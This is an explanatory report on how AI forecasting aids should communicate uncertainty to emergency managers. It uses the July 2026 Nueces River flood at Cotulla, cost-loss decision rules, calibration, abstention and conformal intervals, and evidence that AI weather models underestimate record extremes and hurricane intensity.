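# How AI forecasting aids should communicate uncertainty to emergency decision makers

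## Who decides in an emergency, and what an AI forecast gives them

An AI forecasting aid is software trained on past data to predict a hazard, such as the level of a river, the spread of a fire or the track of a storm. Its user is often an emergency manager, the official who decides on or coordinates evacuations, road closures, flood barriers and crews. Any forecast may be wrong, and a manager who trusts it too much may leave people in houses that are about to flood. Too little trust may lead the manager to ignore a good warning. How the aid should display its confidence, and what it should display when it has no usable forecast, is therefore a safety question separate from how often the aid is right.

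In the United States, forecasters and decision makers mostly work in different offices. Forecasts come from the National Weather Service or a private supplier. The researcher Jessica Jensen, in RAND's *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), describes emergency managers as working behind the scenes to prepare communities and divide resources when information is uncertain, while firefighters and police carry out rescues. The power to order an evacuation often belongs to someone else. In Texas, it belongs to the mayor or the county judge, who heads the county government.

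### A river forecast on its way to Cotulla

KSAT (2026), a San Antonio television station, reported that nearly 480 billion gallons of rain fell on the Texas Hill Country in mid-July 2026. Much of it ran down the Nueces River towards Cotulla, the seat of La Salle County, where about 7,500 people live. The official forecast for that river comes from the West Gulf River Forecast Center, one of the Weather Service's 13 regional river offices. The Center's *River Forecast Timeline* gives the schedule for an ordinary day there.

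At 6:30 in the morning the staff combine radar and rain gauge readings to estimate how much rain has already fallen. At 7:15 they adjust the national rainfall forecast for local conditions. A river model then calculates how much water the soil will absorb and how much will run off, allowing for what upstream dams hold back or release. Forecasters review the result, correct it where they think their knowledge of the river is better than the model's estimate, and release the official forecast between 8 and 9 as a curve of river level against time. The local weather office uses that curve to issue a public warning at about 9:15. Briefings for decision makers follow at 11, and the cycle starts again at 1 in the afternoon. Forecasters can update at any time in between. They issue nothing between 10 at night and 6 in the morning unless the rain warrants it, though the National Weather Service's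 *River Forecast Center Operations* (2021) tells offices to extend their staffing, up to 24 hours a day, when they expect moderate or worse flooding.

On the evening of Friday 17 July, the river at Cotulla stood at 4.1 feet and forecasters expected it to crest at 20.5 feet early the following Wednesday afternoon, according to the official warning that Foreca's *Cotulla Alternative School, TX Weather Warnings* reposted. Flood stage there, the level at which high water starts to threaten people or property, is 15 feet. By Sunday morning, forecasters had raised the forecast crest to 22.1 feet, according to a later warning in Foreca's *Cotulla, TX Weather Warnings*.

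La Salle County had activated its emergency response on Thursday. *Around 350 personnel deployed in La Salle County* (Oates and Sanchez, 2026) reported that by Monday night County Judge Leodoro Martinez III had about 350 responders in place and a yellow alert in force, which told residents to pack a bag and be ready to go. Crews were knocking on doors, focusing on Mustang Creek, the part of the county that has flooded most. A county has to make this kind of decision well before the river crests. Sunday's forecast had the river passing flood stage early on Monday afternoon, and low roads flood first. To find its deadline, a county has to take the hour when water will close the road and subtract the time deputies need to reach every door and families need to leave.

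At 10 a.m. on Tuesday the river was already at 24 feet. On Wednesday it reached 28.96 feet, nearly seven feet above the 22.1-foot crest predicted on Sunday, and almost 600 residents had chosen to stay, according to *Nearly 600 La Salle County residents elect to shelter in place* (Gonzales and Esparza, 2026). Forecasters revise their figures several times a day, so the county may well have had a higher forecast by Monday night, but anyone who began planning on Sunday had to start from the lower one.

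Flash floods develop too quickly for a six-hour cycle. *From Mapping to Prediction* (Graham and Speranza, 2026) recounts how the Guadalupe River at Kerrville rose 26 feet in 45 minutes before dawn in July 2025, in a flood that killed more than 130 people. For such floods, the local weather office issues warnings directly from radar. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) for central Medina County was issued at 10:58 p.m. on 13 July and ran until 3 a.m. It reported that 2 to 4 inches of rain had fallen and that flooding was "ongoing or expected to begin shortly". A manager who receives such a warning has minutes to decide which low-water crossings to close and whom to wake.

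### A fire prediction on its way to the incident commander

On a large wildfire in the United States, the incident commander, the officer in charge of the response, usually has a fire behavior analyst on the planning staff. Suppose a fire is burning in a canyon eight miles from a town, and the meteorologist expects the wind to turn at three the next afternoon. That evening the analyst gathers the latest outline of the fire, maps of vegetation and slope, measurements of how dry the fuel is, and the wind forecast. A spread program uses these to map where the fire could be hour by hour. Some programs simulate the same fire hundreds of times under different weather and map the share of runs in which the fire reaches each spot. The analyst checks the result against what the fire did that day, corrects it, and presents it to the commander before the morning shift.

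The commander uses the forecast to decide where crews work, when they pull out, and whether to ask the sheriff, or whoever has the authority locally, to evacuate the town. Commanders often set a trigger point for the evacuation in advance, such as the fire crossing a certain ridge. They choose that point based on how fast the fire may travel and how long the road out takes to clear. If a wind shift is due at three and the road takes four hours to clear, the commander must decide by eleven.

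The fire commander can walk over and question the analyst, while a county judge reading a river curve can't question the forecaster as easily. But fire predictions are harder to check afterwards, because the crews' work changes where the fire goes.

### Physics, learning, and where AI sits at the end of 2026

A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations to predict what happens next. A learned model starts from the same state but applies relationships extracted from decades of past weather. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains this difference and says that, as a result, learned models run far faster and make different types of errors from physics-based models, so a forecaster who has both gets a better idea of what could happen.

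River models can also be physics-based or learned. Traditional models use equations to represent water moving through soil and channels. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), from the European weather centre, describes a learned model. Its developers trained a neural network on 40 years of reconstructed weather and on flow records from more than 18,000 river basins, so that it could predict river flow from rainfall without hydrological equations. They then trained it again on four years of real weather forecasts, because a model trained only on reconstructed weather can do much worse on the messier forecasts it gets in daily use. Other models are hybrids. AGU's *AI boosts National Water Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold* describes a network that learns to correct the errors of the physics-based National Water Model.

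Established fire-spread programs fall somewhere in between, because they calculate the speed of the flames from wind, slope and moisture but use formulas that researchers fitted to laboratory burns.

AI is most established in the weather step. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, now runs AI global weather models operationally alongside its physics-based ones, and their rain and wind forecasts are available to flood and fire forecasters. In the river step, AI is used but does not yet produce the official forecasts. *Operational use of the NASA SPoRT Machine Learning Hydrologic Forecasts* (Welch, Macneil and colleagues, 2024) reported that river offices were using a machine-learning model from NASA as additional guidance, and NOAA has an agreement with the company Upstream Tech to evaluate another. NASA (2026) has also built a machine-learning system to help Weather Service meteorologists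 forecast flash floods. Google's Flood Hub publishes AI river forecasts directly to the public, up to seven days ahead, for thousands of places worldwide.

People still correct the official river forecast, issue the warning and make the decision. It is easy to mistake other forecasting tools for AI, and to overlook the AI in tools that use it. When D'Hanis, Texas, evacuated in July 2026, officials had a new flood map that showed half the town under water by dark. Graham and Speranza, who write for Esri, a maker of mapping software, present the map as a success. It came from the National Water Center, whose National Water Model is physics-based. Glen Woodbury points out in the RAND discussion that emergency managers already use forecasting and mapping tools that contain AI and do not always know it.

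### The vocabulary of trust and error

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | A set of forecasts for the same event, run with slightly different starting points or models, whose spread indicates uncertainty | Of 31 river forecasts, 20 put the highway under water and 11 leave it dry. |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probability and observed frequency | Of the 100 times an aid gave a levee a 30% chance of overtopping, water came over about 30 times. |
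| Failure mode | A describable condition under which the aid tends to be wrong | A river model predicts too low a crest when the rain is heavier than any in its training data. |
| Abstention | The aid's refusal to give a forecast, with or without passing the case to a person | Smoke hides the fire's edge from the satellite, so the program shows no spread map and alerts the analyst. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking and judgment | A duty officer stops phoning ranchers upstream once the county buys a flood dashboard. |
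| Omission error | Failing to act because the aid raised no alarm | The dashboard stays green, and nobody closes the low-water crossing. |
| Commission error | Acting on the aid's wrong advice although other evidence spoke against it | A commander sends a crew up a road that the map marks as safe, after a lookout has radioed that fire is near it. |
| Overreliance | Following the aid where the information then available favoured another decision | A manager keeps a campground open on a forecast of low water while the gauge upstream already reads above the predicted crest. |
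| Underreliance | Setting the aid aside where the information then available favoured following it | A manager ignores a well-tested flood forecast because the sky over the town is clear. |

Overreliance and underreliance should be judged by what the manager could have known at the time. An official who prepared Cotulla for 22 feet on Sunday, with no better figure available, did not over-rely on that figure, even though the river reached 29 feet. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so one flood can neither confirm nor refute a 30% forecast.

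The share of ensemble members that forecast flooding on the highway is also not automatically a probability. NOAA's AI ensemble has 31 members, and a hybrid that adds the physics-based ensemble has 62, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). If the members share a bias, they can agree closely and all be wrong. Only a comparison with past events shows whether flooding has occurred about 65% of the time when 20 of 31 members forecast it.

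### Three things a manager may be unsure of

"How sure are you?" can mean three different things when put to a forecaster. It may be about the hazard, such as whether the Nueces will pass 22 feet by Wednesday. That depends mostly on rain, some of which has yet to fall, and an ensemble gives a reasonable picture of it. The question may be about the model, and whether it has a good record on this river at levels this high. An ensemble can miss problems with the model, since every member may use the same river model with the same wrong channel depth. Or the question may be about the impact, meaning which houses and roads the water will reach and who will still be there when it does.

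Users mix up uncertainty about the hazard, the model and the impact, which matters because each has a different remedy. Waiting for the next rainfall forecast reduces uncertainty about the hazard. It won't correct a model that has the river channel wrong, so the manager then needs a second model or a forecaster who knows the river. The best way to judge the impact may be to send a deputy to look at the road and count the cars outside the houses.

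A river forecast includes predicted rain only up to a certain number of hours ahead. The National Weather Service warns in its instruction that partners and the public may assume the forecast counts all the rain from an approaching storm, including rain after that cut-off. Readers who make this mistake may underestimate how high the river could rise. The instruction's remedy is to include more hours of rain when moderate or worse flooding looks likely. This helps, but there is still a cut-off that readers may not know about.

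Doubt about impact causes trouble even when the other two doubts are small. *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions* (Tran, Huan and colleagues) describes Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in 2013. Forecasters predicted the landfall accurately two days ahead, but many residents did not understand the term "storm surge", and more than 7,000 people died. Some forecasters now describe what the water will do as well as how high it will rise. In July 2026 they warned that the Nueces River near Asherton could spread more than a mile wide and make Highway 85 impassable (Davies, 2026, Texas Public Radio). A sheriff can act on that warning without knowing what a river stage in feet means at that location.

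### The conditions of the work

More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one permanent full-time employee or none, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025). Many directors hold a second post, and some are volunteers. The laboratory contacted 7,164 local jurisdictions, and 1,689 agencies responded. If the most stretched offices were also the least likely to complete a long survey, the true share with so few staff is higher. ProPublica found a director in Saluda County, South Carolina, whose team of six also runs the county's IT department and a spay and neuter program. A director in that position will not study a model's technical documentation during a flood, and may not have studied it beforehand.

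Textbook decision methods require people to list the options, weigh each one and gather missing information. In *The current state and future needs of decision making*, a review of Australian practice, Bearman, Hayes and colleagues (2025) note that emergency commanders rarely have the time or information for this, and that the situation will probably have changed before they finish. Experienced commanders tend instead to recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and do what worked then. When an incident is unfamiliar, they form a working hypothesis, act on it cautiously and revise it as reports come in. A forecast has to fit into that process, and it competes for attention with everything else that arrives. Officials who spoke to Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, described sifting a great deal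 of "white noise" and fearing that misreading the one signal that mattered would lead them to act wrongly or not at all.

People learn to recognize a situation through practice, and the worst events are too rare to provide much. According to Judge Martinez, La Salle County had last seen a flood of this size in 2013. A manager may see two in a career, too few to learn from experience when to trust a forecasting aid on that river. The software may have the same limitation, because a learned model also has few extreme floods to learn from.

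These decisions are also public. Texas evacuated more than 80 people from campgrounds before the rivers rose in July 2026, and Governor Greg Abbott attributed the state's more aggressive response to the previous year's deaths, according to News From The States' *Live updates* (2026). Abbott also promised a review of the new flood to see whether the state needed more laws. Reviewers know how high the river rose, which officials did not know when they decided. An emergency manager who expects such a review has reason to want a record of what the forecast showed at the time, including how uncertain it was.

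## What decision theory says a forecast should state

Emergency managers may have to defend their decisions afterwards, so they need a rule for when a chance of flooding is high enough to act on. Weather forecasters have had one since the 1920s. It compares the cost of protection with the loss that protection would prevent, and it shows what a forecast must contain to be usable.

### The cost-loss rule

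Suppose a flood would do $4 million in damage to a town's water treatment works, and the town can prevent all of it by spending $200,000 on crews, pumps and overtime to put up a temporary barrier. Without the barrier, the average cost is the chance of a flood multiplied by $4 million. That equals $200,000 when the chance is 5%, so the barrier is cheaper on average only when the chance of a flood is above 5%.

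C is the cost of protecting, L is the loss that protection avoids, and p is the probability of the flood. Waiting costs pL on average and protecting costs C, so the town should protect when p is greater than C/L, its action threshold. Richardson derives the rule this way for users of weather forecasts in *Predictability and economic value*.

L includes only the damage that protection would prevent. *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning* (Verkade and Werner, 2011) separates avoidable from unavoidable loss in a case study of a river in Glasgow. Residents there get a few hours' notice, enough to carry belongings upstairs but not to save walls and floors. That damage happens with or without a warning, so L excludes it. A manager who counted it in L would set the threshold too low and protect too often.

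The rule gives the lowest average cost over many decisions, but it doesn't guarantee a good result on any one of them. At a 6% chance of a flood, the town should put up its barrier, even though the river will stay low about 94 times in 100.

The rule also depends on the probability being right, and errors matter most when they move the forecast across somebody's threshold. Suppose the aid gives 2% on days when floods in fact follow 8% of the time. The town waits because 2% is below its threshold of 5%. Waiting on those days costs $320,000 on average (8% of $4 million), while the barrier costs $200,000, so the error costs the town an average of $120,000 each time. A forecast of 20% would have been further from the truth but would have done no harm, because the town would have put up the barrier, which is the right decision at 8%.

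### Why a yes or no is not enough

Clearing a warehouse beside the same river also costs $200,000 but saves only $400,000 worth of stock, so its threshold is 50%. When the chance of a flood is 20%, the town should protect itself and the warehouse owner should wait. If the aid shows only "flood" or "no flood", whoever programmed it has already chosen one threshold for both.

The Glasgow study gives an idea of how much harm this can do. Verkade and Werner reran almost 11 years of forecasts for the river, the White Cart Water. Three hours ahead, forecasts of a single water level predicted 6 of the 15 occasions when the river passed flood level. Acting whenever the forecast probability of flooding was 10% or more would have covered all 15, with 17 false alarms. The table applies the town's and the warehouse's costs to those counts.

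| Rule for acting | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms | Cost to the town | Cost to the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 15 | 0 | $60.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Act when the single forecast is above flood level | 6 | 9 | 2 | $37.6 million | $5.2 million |
| Act at a probability of 10% or more | 15 | 0 | 17 | $6.4 million | $6.4 million |
| Act at a probability of 50% or more | 11 | 4 | 5 | $19.2 million | $4.8 million |

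Acting at 10% is by far the best of these rules for the town, but for the warehouse it is worse than never acting. The sample is only fifteen floods. Verkade and Werner also ran the river model on rainfall that had already been measured, so live forecasts would do worse. Even so, no single alarm threshold would suit both users, and a probability lets each apply its own.

Real thresholds are often low. Richardson lists estimates of 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood incident management* (Dale, Ji and colleagues, 2013) calculates a threshold of 4% for England's Colne Barrier, which protects Colchester from the sea and costs about £4,000 to close. This was the lowest probability above zero that the 24-member ensemble forecast could express, because each member represents about 4%.

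A single probability of flooding also doesn't show how bad the flood would be. Dale and colleagues tested a method for the barrier that estimates the damage from the water level in each ensemble member and averages the results. In their illustration, 9 of the 24 members pass the level where flooding begins, and the highest passes it by only about four centimetres. The average damage is still £101,144, about 25 times the cost of closing the barrier. The method can also favour acting on a small chance of a very deep flood, which a simple count of members would miss. To use it, a manager needs to know the chance of the water reaching each of several levels.

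### Checking the probabilities

A reliability diagram shows how well an aid is calibrated. It groups past forecasts that gave about the same probability and plots a point for each group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points for a well-calibrated aid lie along the diagonal. The aid that misled the town would have a point above the diagonal, at a stated probability of 2% and an observed frequency of 8%.

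Richardson notes that forecasters can generally correct this kind of error by relabelling, so that 2% becomes 8%. But they need enough past cases to detect the error. Fifty forecasts of 2% should be followed by one flood on average if the forecasts are right, and by four if the true chance is 8%, a difference that luck can easily hide.

Calibration isn't enough to make an aid useful. If a river floods on 20 days in 1,000, an aid that displayed 2% every day would be perfectly calibrated. It might help the town decide whether to build a permanent wall, but not which days to put up a barrier. The town would never put one up, and the 20 floods would cost it $80 million.

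Another calibrated aid might give 30% on 50 of those days, 15 of which bring floods, and about 0.5% on the other 950, which bring the remaining five. Its probabilities separate dangerous days from safe ones, which calibration doesn't require. The town would spend $10 million on barriers and lose $20 million in the five floods it didn't prepare for, $30 million in all. Perfect forecasts would have reduced the total to $4 million, so this aid achieves about two thirds of the possible saving.

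The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0. A perfect score is 0. The aid that always gives 2% scores 0.0196 and the more informative aid scores 0.0155, a 21% improvement that looks modest beside a saving of $50 million.

Richardson shows that the Brier score, measured as an improvement over the base rate, equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Few of those users would have thresholds as low as an emergency manager's. An aid that gives 2% where the truth is 8% worsens its average score on those days by only 0.0036. One that gives 60% where the truth is 80% worsens it by 0.04, eleven times as much, though the town would protect either way. A supplier can therefore report a good Brier score for an aid that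 fails at the probabilities the town acts on. The town should ask to see the reliability diagram around its own threshold. It could also work out after a season whether following the forecasts would have saved money, as Palmer and Richardson suggest in *Decisions, decisions…!*.

### When to withhold a forecast

Sometimes the best output is no forecast. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the theory of abstention to work in 1970, including C. K. Chow's. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a yes-or-no event. Every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and every abstention carries a smaller penalty, c. If the probability of a flood is p, the answer "flood" has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, and "no flood" has a p chance. The program should abstain when both chances are at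 least c. With c at 0.2, it abstains whenever the probability of a flood is between 20% and 80%.

This version treats a missed flood and a false alarm as equally bad, which isn't true for the town. It also gives abstention a fixed price, when the real price depends on what happens next. Suppose the aid passes difficult cases to a river forecaster. The delay, D, costs $20,000 in extra overtime. The forecaster then orders the barrier or doesn't, and gets a share e of cases wrong, whether or not a flood is coming. The average cost of passing the case on is

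D + p[(1 − e)C + eL] + (1 − p)eC.

The part in square brackets is the cost when a flood comes, and the last part is the cost of needless barriers.

| True chance of flood | Wait | Protect | Pass to a forecaster who is wrong 10% of the time | Pass to a forecaster who is wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80,000 | $200,000 | $51,200 | $132,800 |
| 5% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $68,000 | $182,000 |
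| 8% | $320,000 | $200,000 | $84,800 | $231,200 |
| 30% | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $208,000 | $592,000 |

With the better forecaster, abstaining has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a flood is between about 1% and 29%. With the worse one, that range shrinks to between about 4% and 6%, and outside it, abstaining only replaces the aid's errors with human ones. A forecaster who tossed a coin would never be worth asking. Asking helps when the forecaster can get information that the aid lacks, such as by phoning someone upstream, but a forecaster who only rereads the aid's output adds delay without improving the decision.

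Delay can also remove the choice. If crews need six hours to build the barrier and any flood would arrive in seven, a two-hour review leaves too little time to build it. At an 8% chance of flooding, abstention then has an expected cost of $340,000, more than simply waiting.

Abstention also fails when the aid is confidently wrong. If the aid gives 2% when the true probability is 8%, the case still falls within the range for consulting the better forecaster, and the town avoids most of the loss. If the aid gives 0.5%, the case falls outside that range and nobody consults the forecaster. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate.

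Hendrickx and colleagues therefore distinguish two grounds for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't distinguish between the possible outcomes, perhaps because the same rainfall sometimes causes a flood and sometimes doesn't. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data, for example because the rain is heavier than any in that data. A separate program can check for novelty before the forecasting model runs, so the check doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But it doesn't test whether the model's forecast would have been right, so it may withhold good forecasts along with bad ones.

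Developers usually plot the error rate against the share of cases the model declines. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a stricter standard for answering leads to more refusals, which a developer has to balance against errors. An aid can therefore have a very low error rate on the cases it answers because it declines every flood that is hard to forecast. The error rate that matters to a county also includes the cases it had to decide without the aid.

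### Choosing when to hand over

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) built that idea into the model's training in *Predict Responsibly*. In their method, learning to defer, the model learns to hand a case to a person when the person is likely to do better on it, allowing for a fixed penalty per handover. Their example is a skin cancer detection program that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. They also prove that when the person's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the older method with a fixed penalty.

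Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly artificial data with simulated decision makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. The combined system became more accurate or fairer, but that is weak evidence about how it would perform with a real forecaster working overnight. For floods, the harder problem is getting enough data, because the model needs records of people's judgments on many comparable events to learn where they do better. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling records from many decision makers. That would help with ordinary high water, but few forecasters anywhere have faced a record flood, which is when the choice of whether to defer to the forecaster matters most.

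### Intervals with a guarantee

Many river forecasts give a water level and no probability, so users need a range around it. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) reviews conformal prediction, which builds such a range from a model's past errors. Suppose developers test a model on 99 floods it did not train on and sort the errors in its crest forecasts by size. If the 90th smallest error is 2.5 feet, a new forecast of 22 feet gets a range from 19.5 to 24.5 feet.

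If the new flood is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, that range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true crest. This is because the new flood's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than 2.5 feet. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because its larger past errors make the range wider.

The condition is exchangeability, meaning the old and new cases could be shuffled without changing their probabilities. An unprecedented flood violates this condition because, when rain is heavier than any in the records, the error is much more likely to rank near the top than anywhere else. Asking for 99% confidence would only widen the range to the largest of the 99 past errors. A miss of nearly seven feet, like the one between Sunday's forecast and Wednesday's crest at Cotulla, could still fall outside that range.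 The problem may be growing, since Tran and colleagues report that record-breaking rainfall since the 1990s has departed substantially from historical patterns.

Even when the condition holds, the 90% guarantee applies only on average across all floods. If 10 of every 100 floods are large, the ranges could miss every large one and still meet the guarantee. Bellotti and Zhao advise users to keep testing how often the ranges are right, and a county should ask for a separate test on high crests.

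The confidence level also has to suit the decision. A 90% range leaves a 10% chance that the crest falls outside it. If that chance is split equally above and below, the chance of a crest above the top of the range is 5%, which is the town's threshold. The town should protect whenever the top of the range is above flood level, even if the central forecast is well below it. The warehouse, with its threshold of 50%, should use the middle of the range.

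### Does the rule survive practice?

The rule works with any unit in which the manager can compare the outcomes, so it doesn't strictly need a price on lives, which many people say nobody can set. Dale and colleagues suggest weighing the lives that an evacuation may save against the lives it may take. If moving the frail residents of a nursing home would cause 0.2 deaths on average, and leaving them in a flood would cause four, the threshold is again 5%. Richardson suggests asking instead which outcomes the manager prefers. The manager might say at what chance of disaster they would accept the certain disruption of an evacuation, and that chance is the threshold. The rule also allows for a manager who dreads a large loss and so chooses a lower threshold than the money alone would suggest.

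Estimates of loss can be as uncertain as the forecast. For the Thames Barrier, Dale and colleagues assumed that one closure costs £100,000. Their estimate of the average damage it prevents ranged from £200,000 to £630,000, depending mostly on how high the water must rise before homes flood. The probability threshold for closing the barrier therefore ranged from 16% to 50%. They propose treating the threshold as a range. A forecast of 5% would mean leaving the barrier open and one of 80% would mean closing it, while at 30% the decision would depend on other considerations, such as a festival on the flood plain. They also ask officials who overrule the calculation to record why.

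False alarms may also make people stop responding to warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this effect to the model. In its simplest version, the share of people who obey a warning equals the forecast probability at which the authority issues it, so if the authority warns at 10%, a tenth of people obey. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and protection costs almost nothing, the loss avoided by warning at a threshold t is proportional to t(1 − t²). This is greatest at a threshold of about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would set the threshold near zero.

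Roulston and Smith chose that response curve for simplicity, and they say that the real one is poorly understood. When they modelled rare events and very intolerant users, raising the threshold cut costs by less than 5%, because forecasts rarely gave a high enough probability to persuade those users. Experiments can test whether false alarms weaken later responses. Roulston and Smith recommend keeping forecasting separate from deciding. An authority may choose a higher threshold for public warnings, but the forecaster should still report the probability unaltered. The town's barrier crew works under orders and is less likely than a neighbourhood to stop responding, so the town has little reason to use the public's threshold for its crew.

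Some emergency managers would prefer not to state low probabilities at all, arguing that a small number discourages people from complying (Michaels, 2014, *Probabilistic forecasting and the reshaping of flood risk management*). An evacuation may have to start days ahead, when the chance of severe weather in any one area is still below 20%. Public messages should therefore be worded carefully, but the official who must decide should still see the number, since 15% is three times the nursing home's threshold.

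The simple rule also leaves out time. In Glasgow, Verkade and Werner estimated that perfect warnings would reduce yearly flood damage by 2% if given an hour ahead and by 11% if given five hours ahead, because residents could save more. But the single-level forecasts became less accurate at longer lead times. They predicted ten floods and missed two at one hour ahead, and predicted six and missed nine at six hours ahead. Most users did best with five hours' warning, though those for whom protection cost more than about 80% of what it saved did best with one hour. A manager therefore needs to know the forecast probability at the last moment when protection can still begin, and roughly how much that protection can still save.

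Before that moment, the manager can also wait for another forecast, which is different from deciding not to protect. Suppose the chance of a flood is 8% now, and the next forecast, in six hours, has a 40% chance of raising it to 20% and a 60% chance of lowering it to zero. Building the barrier now costs $200,000. Waiting and building only if the chance rises costs $80,000 on average if the crews can still finish in time, and $320,000 on average if they can't. The choice depends on when the next forecast is due, how much the flood chance may change and how long the barrier takes to build. The aid should display the first two.

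When an aid gives no forecast, the manager still has to make the same decision, but with less information. Even doing nothing is a decision to wait while the river rises. An aid with no usable forecast should therefore show why, when one should be available, and what the manager can use in the meantime, such as the latest gauge reading or how often similar rain has caused a flood.

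## What AI forecasting systems in use get wrong and what they tell their users

The cost-loss rule helps only if the forecast probability is roughly right and reaches the person who has to decide. Published scores of past forecasts give evidence on whether the probabilities are roughly right. Looking at what the systems display is enough to tell whether the probabilities reach the decision maker.

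### Weather beyond the record

AI weather models are more accurate than the leading physics-based model on ordinary days but less accurate on record-breaking ones. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models (GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai) with HRES, the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast. They also tested the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for daily use.

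They started from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2017, the period on which most of these models had trained. For every point on land, they noted the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in each calendar month. Then they looked for moments in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. In 2020 they found 162,751 records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

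Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models did better than HRES on wind. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days, which evacuations depend on most, and shrank beyond about five days.

The learned models consistently forecast record heat as too mild, record cold as too warm and record wind as too weak. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Adding a fixed amount to each forecast would not correct the error, because it is small when a record barely falls and largest in the worst disasters.

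The models also tended to miss the same records. A manager who sees two AI forecasts agree on a mild outcome may take this as confirmation, but the agreement is weak evidence if both models learned from the same data.

Scoring models only on days when something extreme happened can make a model that predicts extremes too often look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored the cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still scored better.

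Newer models may do better. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the study, says in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) that the three models belong to an "older generation". Each gives a single forecast, while many newer models produce a range of possible outcomes and so should be less likely to predict a mild average. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newer models, but they expect similar problems because those models are trained on the same historical data.

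The study also left out rain, because the reconstruction is unreliable for rain, so its findings apply to floods only indirectly. In one encouraging case, GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

### Hurricanes: the right place, the wrong strength

The best evidence on newer models comes from hurricane forecasts, because the US National Hurricane Center scores its own forecasts and the main computer models after every season. It reports skill, the percentage by which a forecast's average error is smaller than that of a simple formula based on past storms. A model with zero skill is no better than the formula. If the formula misses wind speed by 20 knots on average and a model misses by 15, the model's skill is 25%.

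In the Atlantic in 2025, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks slightly better than the Center's official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). In the eastern Pacific, its track forecasts were better than the official ones from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official Atlantic forecasts of wind strength were better than the model's at 12 and 96 hours and about equal at other times. The comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, which came before the model was available.

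The model continued to lead in track forecasting in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones. A consensus that combines several models and corrects their known biases did better than both.

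Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the research paper behind Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), so they are not independent. But their own agency's forecasts did worse in the figures, which makes favouritism an unlikely explanation.

A good score on one part of a forecast can mislead users about the rest. ECMWF's AI weather model predicted hurricane tracks in 2025 better than its physics-based model but had no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI model's winds were almost 29 knots too weak on average. An error of that size would make a Category 3 hurricane with 100-knot winds look like a Category 1. A manager who had seen the model place several storms correctly would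 have had good reason to trust it, and the track map would have given no sign that the winds were wrong.

The poor intensity forecasts may have causes other than AI, because ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill at forecasting intensity that year. Both ECMWF models use grids too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. But DeepMind's model forecasts intensity well with grid squares 28 kilometres across, about as coarse as those of ECMWF's AI model. The difference probably comes from training, which for DeepMind's model included records of nearly 5,000 past storms and their measured strength.

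ECMWF trained its model only on gridded weather data, with the aim of keeping the average error small. If a storm's strongest winds could hit either of two places, a model trained this way scores best by forecasting moderate wind at both. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* explains that this smoothing helps make the tracks accurate but also leads the model to underestimate extremes.

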